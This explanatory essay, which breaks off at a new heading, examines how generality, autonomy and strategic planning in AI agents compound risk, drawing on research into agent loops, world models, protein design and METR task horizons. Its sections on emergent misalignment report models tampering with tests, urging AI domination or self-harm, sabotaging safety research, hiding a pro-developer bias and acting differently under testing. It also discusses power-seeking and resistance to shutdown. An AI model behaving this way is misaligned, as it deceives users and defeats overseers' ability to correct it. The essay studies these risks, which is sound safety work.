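# How generality, autonomy and strategic planning in AI systems combine to compound risk

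## The three properties and the claim about their combination

One argument in AI safety holds that a system combining generality, autonomy and strategic planning is more dangerous than the separate dangers of each would suggest. Generality is the breadth of tasks and domains in which a system is competent. Autonomy is the degree to which it acts without a person directing or approving each step. Strategic planning means choosing actions now for their effects many steps later, taking into account how other people and systems will respond. According to the argument, the combination is more dangerous because each property removes a limit on the damage. A narrow system can do harm only in its own domain, a closely supervised one can do only the harm its supervisors miss, and one that does not plan will not work around obstacles. If a system with none of these limits pursued a goal its makers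 did not intend, it could do so in many domains, with nobody checking its steps, and plan around attempts to stop it.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) explained the worry by comparing it to a nuclear accident. Contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it does not work against the people cleaning it up, the way a capable agent with a bad objective might.

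### From language model to agent

Most of the systems in this debate have a large language model at their centre. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. It is made up of billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers build these models in stages. In the pre-training stage, they run the network over billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) attributes the breadth of these models to the many different abilities a network needs to predict text well across subjects such as law, chemistry and computer code.

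Post-training follows, and much of it uses reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer or a series of actions, a scoring process assigns a reward or penalty, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score reflects which outputs people preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Such a score usually depends only on the result, so the model can find methods that nobody wrote down. This is a large part of why the technique produces useful problem-solvers. It is also how reward hacking arises, where a model scores well without doing what its designers intended. For example, a coding model can tamper with the tests instead of fixing the program.

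A trained model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, memory and permissions so that it can pursue a task over many steps. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) explains how this works in Codex, the company's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's documentation. The Codex software assembles a prompt containing the request, a list of available tools and a description of the agent's permissions (which folders it may change, whether it has network access and when it must ask before running a command). The model then either gives a final reply or requests a tool, such as a command that displays a file. If it requests a tool, Codex runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model gives a final reply, and a single user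 message can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The growing prompt serves as working memory. Because a model can process only a limited length of text at once, Codex replaces the prompt with a shorter one when it passes a set length, so that the agent can continue the task.

Much of what an agent can do therefore depends on its affordances, which are the tools, data, permissions and networks it can use outside the model. The same model can run with a person approving its commands or with far fewer pauses for approval. The Codex sandbox, which restricts what commands can access, covers only the command tool that Codex supplies, so tools that a user attaches from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue more generally in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that one underlying model can make very different agents, depending on its surroundings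 and tools.

### Matters of degree

Each of the three properties comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality from a system that masters one game to one that performs every human cognitive task. For autonomy, they adapt the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. At the bottom, a system acts only as a person dictates. In the middle, it does most of the work but needs a person's input for critical decisions, and at the top, it does everything without oversight. A system can move up this scale only if the people in charge oversee it less often or less strictly.

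"Autonomy" has another meaning, which causes some confusion. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 scholarly works, traces one strand of usage to the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for whom a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own observations. A bidding program that runs fixed rules all night has almost no autonomy by this standard, but it has a lot in the sense that matters for human oversight, because nobody approves its bids.

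Planning is harder to grade. Carlsmith describes a planner as a system that selects and carries out actions to serve its objectives, using a model of the world that links actions to outcomes. A system that only writes out a plan on request does not qualify. He also requires strategic awareness, which means that the system's model of the world must represent how gaining or losing power would affect its plans. His test is whether the system could answer, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. A chat model may answer such questions fluently and still fail the condition, because the system must also use this knowledge when it makes plans.

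Researchers often use task length as a rough proxy for planning ability. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake. Aguirre points out that if a task has 20 steps and all must go right, a system that gets each step right 97 per cent of the time finishes only about half its attempts (0.97 to the power of 20 is 0.54). At 99.9 per cent per step, it finishes 98 per cent. This calculation assumes that the system never recovers from a mistake, though real agents sometimes do. Even so, a modest gain in reliability can turn a system that people must keep checking into one that they are tempted to leave alone.

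The table compares four kinds of system by property. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and ChatGPT-3.5, an early chat model without tools. The other two rows extend their approach to systems they did not score.

| System | Generality | Autonomy | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction bidding bot | Very low: one kind of market | High within its budget: no person approves single bids | Low: reacts to prices and remaining funds |
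| AlphaGo | Very low: Go only | Intermediate: picks every move, while people start and end games | Deep but confined: looks many moves ahead, allows for the opponent's replies, models only the board |
| Chat model without tools | Fairly high: advice, translation, code and more | Low: replies, then waits for a person to act | Writes plans but cannot carry them out |
| Coding agent of 2026 | Fairly high, and wider with each added tool | Adjustable: high when few actions need approval | Substantial: splits a task into steps and revises the plan as results arrive |

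The planning column departs from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who measure "goal complexity" and rank AlphaGo below ChatGPT-3.5 on it because AlphaGo has one simple aim, to win, while the chat model handles many kinds of complicated requests. But AlphaGo looks ahead and acts on what it finds, so Carlsmith counts it as a planner, though one without strategic awareness. The argument about compounding depends on how deeply a system plans, which is different from the variety of goals it can handle. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also scored a Waymo driverless car, a commercial product that combines two of the three properties. It rates high on autonomy, goal complexity and power to affect the world, but only medium on generality, since it handles only the tasks that driving requires.

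### Capability, alignment and control

A capability is something a system can do, and researchers call the system's tendency to do it a propensity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the ability to undermine human control as one research question, and how often and why systems use that ability as another.

A system is misaligned when it pursues a goal that conflicts with the intentions or limits set by the people responsible for it. Those people can want different things, so a system may be aligned with one party and not another. For example, a model that follows its developer's wishes may refuse a user's request. Human control is people's ability to reliably direct, constrain and stop a system, and loss of control means they can no longer do so.

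Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, say that perfect alignment with the developer would be enough for the developer to keep control. They add that control does not strictly require alignment, because people could in principle control a misaligned system with good enough safety measures. Whether any measures are good enough for a highly capable system is disputed.

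Generality, autonomy and planning are not dangerous by themselves, because a system could have all three and still do exactly what its operators want. The argument also depends on misalignment, or at least a serious chance of it, and on a reason why a misaligned system would resist correction. Its proponents find that reason in instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve something else. Resources and continued operation, for example, help with almost any objective. Power-seeking means acquiring or keeping resources, access or influence for this sort of reason, and a good planner can find it useful even if no one programmed it in.

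### Four lists of ingredients

Writers who warn about combinations of properties disagree about which ones to include. Carlsmith lists advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. By advanced capability he means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. The system need not be general, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. It need not be autonomous either. A system that can only answer questions counts as an agent in his sense if it plans its answers in pursuit of an objective. Carlsmith assigns rough probabilities to an argument about this class of systems, but grants that the class is broad enough to include systems that may threaten nobody.

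Aguirre combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, by which he means competence at cognitive tasks, and he locates the danger where all three are high. Carlsmith lists planning instead of intelligence, while Aguirre treats planning as one of the abilities that autonomy requires. A system that plans brilliantly but submits every action to a person for approval therefore falls inside Carlsmith's class but apparently outside the combination Aguirre considers dangerous. This lets Aguirre recommend powerful "Tool AI" that lacks one of his properties, whereas on Carlsmith's definition requiring approval does not by itself make a system safe, because the approver might be persuaded or might not understand the plan.

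*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) gives an earlier list of four properties that make a system more of an agent, "particularly in combination". Each is a matter of degree. Underspecification is the ability to reach a goal without instructions on how, and directness of impact is affecting the world with no human in between. Goal-directedness is behaving as if designed for a particular measurable objective, and long-term planning is making decisions that build on one another over time. Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers and writes the text, while a more agentic system does all of this given only the topic. Factory robots work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product in front of them, and Chan and colleagues call them autonomous without agency.

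Their list omits generality, and they worry about slow, diffuse harms that do not depend on a struggle for power. For example, recommendation systems may learn to shift users' preferences because doing so raises a long-term engagement score. They also address the objection that calling software an agent may excuse the people who built it. They reply that responsibility can stay with the person who delegates, as when the law holds an employer liable for negligent hiring after an employee causes harm. That seems right about liability, but it doesn't explain how a responsible person could prevent the harm.

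Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AI systems by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They use efficacy, the power to affect an environment, in place of intelligence. Efficacy depends as much on the environment as on the system. For example, an agent with tightly limited actions in the physical world gets the same score as one with broader powers that must work through human intermediaries. They aim to classify systems so that oversight can fit each kind, and they offer no theory of how risk grows as the scores rise together.

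Of the three properties, generality and autonomy come from Aguirre, and strategic planning comes from Carlsmith. Intelligence is not listed separately, because a system must be competent at the tasks it takes on to be general in the relevant sense. Efficacy is covered under affordances.

### Risks that add and risks that interact

Two risks add when neither affects the other. For a house near a river and under a flight path, the total expected loss is the expected loss from floods plus the expected loss from falling aircraft. Risks interact when one changes the likelihood or size of the other. In this argument, compound risk is risk that exceeds the sum of the risks each source would pose alone, because each source makes the others worse.

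A toy calculation shows how the combined risk can exceed the sum of the separate risks. Let expected harm be *p* × *m* × *s*, where *p* is the chance that a system takes a harmful action, *m* is the chance that nobody catches it in time, and *s* is the size of the resulting damage. Suppose that planning doubles *p*, because harmful actions are useful to a misaligned planner; that autonomy doubles *m*, because fewer people are watching; and that generality doubles *s*, because the damage reaches more domains. Each property alone raises expected harm from a baseline of one to two. All three together raise it to eight, because the factors multiply, whereas adding the three separate increases to the baseline would give only four. Half of the harm in this invented case therefore comes from the combination, and an assessor who tested one property at a time would miss it.

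The combined risk could rise even more sharply. If a catastrophe requires all the properties at once, none of them alone contributes to that risk, and all of it appears when the last property is added. Carlsmith's reasoning is somewhat similar. He argues that a system that does not seek power can cause a lot of harm, but only as much as its existing power allows, and it will not try to keep that power when people step in. People therefore have a good chance of noticing and correcting the problem before it becomes irreversible.

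But these interactions may also reduce risk. A better planner may make fewer careless mistakes, which lowers *p*. A system with broad knowledge may interpret a sloppy instruction as its author intended, where a narrow one would follow it literally. Whether the combination compounds risk cannot be settled by definition, because it depends on which interactions dominate and at what level of ability.

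Empirical studies have not settled how these properties combine. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties considered important in the literature on loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and agency, which in their grouping covers autonomy and generality. Using evidence from systems available up to mid-2025, they rated loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade that reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They did not combine their findings on single properties into one estimate because no validated model specifies how the properties combine. They also note that the threat models in the literature treat these properties as necessary contributors to loss of control, without showing that all of them together would be sufficient.

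## Generality: how skills and faults spread across domains

In the toy calculation, generality's only effect was to let damage reach more domains. Breadth also affects what a system has to know, and how far its skills and faults carry from one kind of task to another. There is a mathematical proof about knowledge, but only experimental evidence about skills and faults, some of it from quite small models.

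### What a general agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its environment works. The environment in their proof has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent chooses between at least two actions. The environment then moves to a next state with a probability, *P*, that depends only on the current state and the action. These probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the current state in full and never acts at random. A world model here is an estimate of *P* for every combination of state, action and next state.

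A goal can be a single target, such as reaching a given state eventually or at the next step, a sequence of targets, or a choice between sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth, *n*, is the number of targets in its longest sequence. An agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, its chance is at least 90 per cent of the best agent's.

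Anyone who can set goals for such an agent and watch what it does can work out *P* to within a known error. If P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

Suppose the true probability *P* is one half and δ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with 101 subgoals, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07. With 10,001 subgoals, the maximum error falls to about 0.007. The ability to handle more subgoals can even make up for poor performance. With δ at 0.9, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, but if its goals have 10,001 subgoals, its behaviour can still be used to estimate *P* to within about 0.02.

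To extract the estimate, an experimenter offers the agent a series of bets. Say the experimenter wants to know how often pulling a lever opens a door. The agent wins if it presses a red button and the door then opens at most 50 times in 100 pulls, or if it presses a blue button and the door then opens more than 50 times. It can't change how often the lever works, so it does best by picking the likelier outcome. If it presses blue, the door probably opens on more than half of all pulls. The experimenter then raises the cut-off step by step until the agent switches to red. If it switches at around 70, the lever works about 70 per cent of the time. The experimenter needs no access to the agent's inner workings, and the proof requires the agent to be competent only at a small family of such bets, not at every goal of that depth.

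Breadth has this consequence only when goals take several steps. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent whose goals concern only the next state. It is optimal whatever the environment's transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices.

The assumptions are strict, but the result still holds when they are loosened somewhat. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the competence condition, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment, as language-model agents usually do. For agents that act partly at random, δ must be below one half,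 and the recovered model is less accurate. Neither paper covers environments whose rules change, which arguably include any where people adapt to the agent.

The theorem concerns what an agent knows. It takes the agent's goal as an input and doesn't predict what the agent will pursue, so the proof holds equally for an agent that only ever pursues goals its operators approve of. It also doesn't establish that the agent consults its model when it plans, only that its behaviour contains the information. For rare events, the theorem's limit on the error can be too loose to be informative. With *P* at 0.001, δ at 0.1 and 101 subgoals, the limit is nearly 0.005, several times the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's condition without having learned how likely a rare event, such as an emergency shutdown, is.

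The result bears on compound risk because, as Richens and colleagues observe, an accurate world model is enough to work out good behaviour for any well-defined objective without further practice. An agent whose tasks depend on how people react has to learn to predict people, and it would still have that knowledge if it came to pursue a goal that nobody intended. This falls short of Carlsmith's strategic awareness, which is specifically about power, but it provides part of the basis for it. Richens and colleagues instead emphasise the benefit that overseers could extract the world model and use it to check the agent's plans, and that the model would become more accurate as the agent became more capable. So far they have demonstrated the extraction only in a small artificial environment.

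### Skills that cross into new fields

The theorem covers many goals in one environment. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge, including knowledge of cause and effect. Experiments are needed to show how well general models adapt in practice, and protein design is a good test because biologists already had specialised AI models for it.

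According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), the company's general-purpose GPT-6 models can design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the model designed a small protein to attach to part of a human receptor. The model first proposed ways the two molecules might interact, then wrote and ran code to explore shapes and amino acids that would support those interactions.

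In the first round of laboratory tests, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional structures of small proteins, each meant to bind to one of five targets. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 bound (10.9 per cent), including at least one for each target. RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reached 19 per cent in the paper that introduced it. OpenAI says such rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers screen the designs beforehand and what they count as binding. In the second round, the models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new sequences bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments from five therapeutic antibodies, 179 still bound to their targets. On MotifBench, a computational test of protein design, 43.7 per cent of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the criteria, against 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly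 below RFdiffusion.

As 凤凰网 stresses, specialised models still did part of the work in the first round, supplying the amino-acid sequences and selecting the candidates for testing. It is also unclear how much of the skill carried over from mathematics and programming and how much came from biology in the training data. But the origin of the skill makes little difference to someone trying to limit what the system can do.

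A general model can also gain a specialised skill by using specialised tools. Anthropic gave two of its Claude models a written protocol of practical knowledge about protein design. The models researched each target, installed and ran open-source design software, and delivered ranked candidates, with no human input into any design decision. Outside laboratories obtained usable measurements for 15 targets, and Claude had designed working binders for 14. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27 per cent) bound. Anthropic puts the typical rate in the field at 10 to 15 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

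Results like these make it harder to restrict a system one domain at a time. A developer can keep a specialised model from the general public, as OpenAI does by limiting its life-sciences model to eligible organisations (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*). But much of protein design consists of geometry, programming and reading papers, and a developer could hardly remove those skills from a general model without ruining it for ordinary users. The developer can still block particular requests or withhold specialised tools. Withholding tools would have stopped most of Claude's work and hampered the first round of OpenAI's, but this measure will get weaker as general models take over more of the steps.

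### Testing without a fixed list of uses

A developer can test an auction bot in simulated auctions because the bot will never do anything else. Nobody has a complete list of uses for a general model, so testers pick the domains where harm would be worst. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers misuse of biology. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the assessment. The model beat every earlier model SecureBio had tested on three of four knowledge benchmarks, and it also did very well on practical tasks, including protein-design workflows.

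Cybersecurity skills require different tests and experts from those used for mathematics and science. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes one model that set records in mathematics and science and also met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. On ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, it scored 100 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

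Testing each domain separately also misses harms that need more than one skill, such as breaking into a company's network and then deceiving its staff. Twenty domains form 190 possible pairs and 1,140 sets of three, which is more than testers can cover. They may not need to cover them all, since most combinations are probably harmless and the worst outcomes seem to cluster in a few fields, but they can still miss a dangerous use that nobody thought to list. Building narrow systems would avoid this problem, but those systems would be less useful. A general model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which makes even the listed domains harder to assess.

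### Faults that spread

A fault that a model picks up in one domain may spread to others. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on code with deliberate security flaws. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples.) The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, as Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues recount in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a follow-up study, reports that some answers said AI should enslave humans and some encouraged users to harm themselves. It also reports that experts surveyed by Betley's team before publication found the result highly unexpected.

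The effect can be large. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports results from fine-tuning an open model, Llama-3.3-70B, on risky financial data. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

In these experiments, people chose the bad examples on purpose, but reward hacking can arise in ordinary training. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study that connected reward hacking with the same kind of spread. Betley's co-author Owain Evans described the study in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Anthropic trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks, and the model became misaligned more broadly. When the researchers had it help with safety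 research in a real codebase, it attempted sabotage. Sabotaging safety research is more worrying than cheating that makes a product worse, because it makes the next fault harder for people to find.

Milder cases appear in publicly released models. In a written summary of the Evans interview, Zershaaneh Qureshi describes an experiment in which users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when users said they might invest in Anthropic, its developer, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI. An apparent loyalty to Anthropic had affected a financial forecast, and Claude did not disclose it in its answer.

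Shared faults may change how failures cluster more than how many occur on average. If 20 narrow systems in 20 domains each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious fault, on average one will be faulty, and the chance that all 20 are faulty is practically zero. If one general system replaces them and has a 5 per cent chance of a fault affecting every domain, the average is still one faulty domain. But the chance that all 20 fail together is now 5 per cent, and the chance that none fails is 95 per cent, compared with 36 per cent before. For small, repairable harms, the two arrangements are about equally bad. The single system is far worse if a catastrophe requires failures in many domains at once, or if sound systems in some domains normally catch the faulty ones.

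### How far the spread goes

Real models fall between these extremes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that narrow training produces broad but uneven misalignment, affecting some test questions much more than others. A model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict which questions would be most affected. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment spreads more when the test prompts are structured like the training prompts.

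Researchers disagree about why emergent misalignment happens. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, argue that models learn to behave badly in general more easily than they learn a narrow rule. General bad behaviour fits the training examples with less error and holds up better when researchers disturb the model. The team could get a model to learn the narrow rule by adding a term to the training objective based on KL divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general misalignment direction, meaning a pattern of internal activity that transfers from one misaligned model to another. They found that bad behaviour depended on how close a test prompt was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Across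 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and misbehaviour was −0.73, where −1 would mean that misbehaviour always fell as distance grew.

If there is one general pattern, developers could monitor and perhaps suppress it. If Li and colleagues are right, the damage is more predictable and weaker in distant domains, but a monitor built for one model may not work on another.

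Emergent misalignment is also hard to measure. Some developers try to prevent it by mixing harmless examples into the training data, but studies have reached different conclusions about whether this works. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to the standard test, because longer test prompts substantially changed the amount of misalignment measured in the same models. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and a figure such as 40.7 per cent applies only to the model, dataset and test prompts that produced it.

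Good behaviour may spread too. Qureshi reports the suggestion that narrow training in good conduct could produce "emergent alignment", the reverse of the effect Betley's team found. There is some evidence for this. When researchers adjusted the misaligned Llama model's internal activity in the direction associated with honesty, its honesty improved and its rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7 per cent to between 20 and 25 per cent. Anthropic had AI agents devise training methods against common failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best method also made models safer in a separate audit based on longer conversations, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Transfer to a new test is less impressive than transfer to a new domain, but it is still evidence against the view that only faults spread.

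Repairs can also leave part of a fault behind. *Conditional misalignment* examines three common remedies: mixing in harmless data, later fine-tuning on helpful and harmless behaviour, and inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, developers request the bad behaviour during training so that the model associates it with the request and does not adopt it generally. After each remedy, a model could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the harmful training data.

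Adding harmless data to a training set can make misalignment worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on examples of reward hacking that came with an inoculation prompt. Training on these examples alone raised the share of misaligned answers under that prompt only slightly, from 4.3 to 6.7 per cent. When the researchers mixed in harmless answers to similar tasks, the share rose to 15.7 per cent. Under an ordinary prompt, it stayed close to its level before fine-tuning.

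Clarke and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the bad examples. Each contains both the task and the unusual prompt, so they don't show which of the two goes with the bad behaviour. Adding harmless examples of the same task without the prompt resolves the ambiguity, and the model ties the behaviour to the prompt. A simple image classifier showed a similar effect, so it isn't specific to language models. An auditor who tested only the reward-hacking examples would have judged them nearly harmless. Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and have not tested whether the effect occurs in pre-training or in full fine-tuning of larger ones. They suggest that developers could remove or standardise the features that identify where each batch of training data came from, but they have not yet tried this.

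## Autonomy: long tasks with little human review

A fault in a model does limited damage when a person reads each answer and decides whether to act on it. When the model acts by itself, nobody checks its actions before they take effect. An autonomous agent can then do a lot of harm through ordinary mistakes, and it would do more if it deliberately pursued an unwanted goal.

### What changes without step-by-step approval

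Mistakes build on one another. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new system and misreads a date format early on. A person approving each step might notice within a minute. If nobody is checking, the agent goes on to produce invoices, reminders and reports from the wrong dates, and by evening someone has to undo all of them. Aguirre's 20-step example concerned the chance of making a mistake, but the damage from a mistake also grows the longer it goes unnoticed.

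Agents also work faster than people can check their work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), reports that agents are typically several times faster than human experts on the tasks they complete. If an agent takes 300 actions in an hour and a careful reviewer needs a minute for each, reviewing that hour of work takes five hours. Someone supervising ten such agents has to check a sample of their actions, let software do the first check or judge only the finished product. The finished product may not show that an agent skipped a test or changed a file along the way.

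These mistakes have direct effects when an AI system has permission to act. A chat model that suggests a command to delete the wrong folder has only produced text, but an agent with permission to delete files can make the same mistake and actually delete the folder. Whether the folder can be recovered then depends on the backups.

### Levels of autonomy, and how much people grant

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the person's role, whereas the scale borrowed from self-driving cars describes what the system does. At the lowest level, the person is an operator, who makes the decisions and calls on the agent for particular actions. The next four roles give the agent increasing autonomy. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent, and either can take over from the other. A consultant offers expertise and preferences while the agent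 leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or is about to do something risky. An observer can only watch and press an emergency stop.

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from the model's capability. The approver level is probably the hardest to judge from outside. Its safety depends on both the rule that decides which actions need approval and the person's willingness to read each request before agreeing to it.

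In early 2026, Anthropic published data on how much autonomy people grant AI agents, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. The median stretch of uninterrupted work by Claude Code, its coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users who had completed hundreds of sessions.

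Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. That can be a sensible way to supervise, but it works only if the person is watching and the action is reversible. In a wider sample of tool use by customers building on its models, Anthropic estimated that 73 per cent of actions had some human involvement and only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, though that would still be 8,000 in every million actions.

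### How METR measures the length of tasks

Usage data show how long people let agents run, while METR's time horizon measures how hard a task the agents can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56. One of the longest, at eight hours, was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

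METR first had skilled professionals, who averaged about five years of relevant experience, attempt the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. AI agents then attempted the same tasks, and software scored the results. In its current procedure, METR runs each agent six times on each task and checks suspicious successes for reward hacking.

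The next step is to fit a curve. Success falls as tasks get longer, and METR models the fall with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve running from nearly 1 to nearly 0, against the logarithm of task length. If *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and β sets how steeply the curve falls, the chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^β]

When *t* equals *h*, this equals one half. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8. Plotting each model's horizon against its release date gives a trend.

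A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run. The agent may finish in 20 minutes or fail in five. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because long tasks are hard when later steps depend on earlier ones. The blog post accompanying the paper, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), observes that agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills each step requires.

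### The estimates from 2025 to November 2026

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 per cent horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, along with better logical reasoning and tool use.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, re-estimated 14 models on 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Over the whole period, the time horizon doubled every 196 days, close to the earlier estimate of seven months. But the newer tasks made recent progress look faster, shortening the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131 since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 since 2024.

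In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, compared with about five for the previous leader, released two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026) described that month, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, how quickly events had overtaken the forecast.

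| Model | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | METR, Time Horizon 1.1 |
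| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |

The intervals widen because the newest models succeed at nearly everything in the suite, so few tasks remain for measuring where they start to fail. People had completed timed attempts at only five of the 31 longest tasks, and METR estimated the completion times for the rest. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May 2026, it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

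METR's larger update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. It attributes a doubling time of four months to the original plot, but the original paper found seven. Four months is close to the post-2023 trend in Time Horizon 1.1.

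Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that this was unsurprising. Reinforcement learning has produced its largest gains where software can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

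This matters for oversight as well as forecasting. Software that can't assess the quality of a piece of work can't replace the human reviewer, so agents are weakest at the work that is hardest to supervise automatically.

### Objections to the measure

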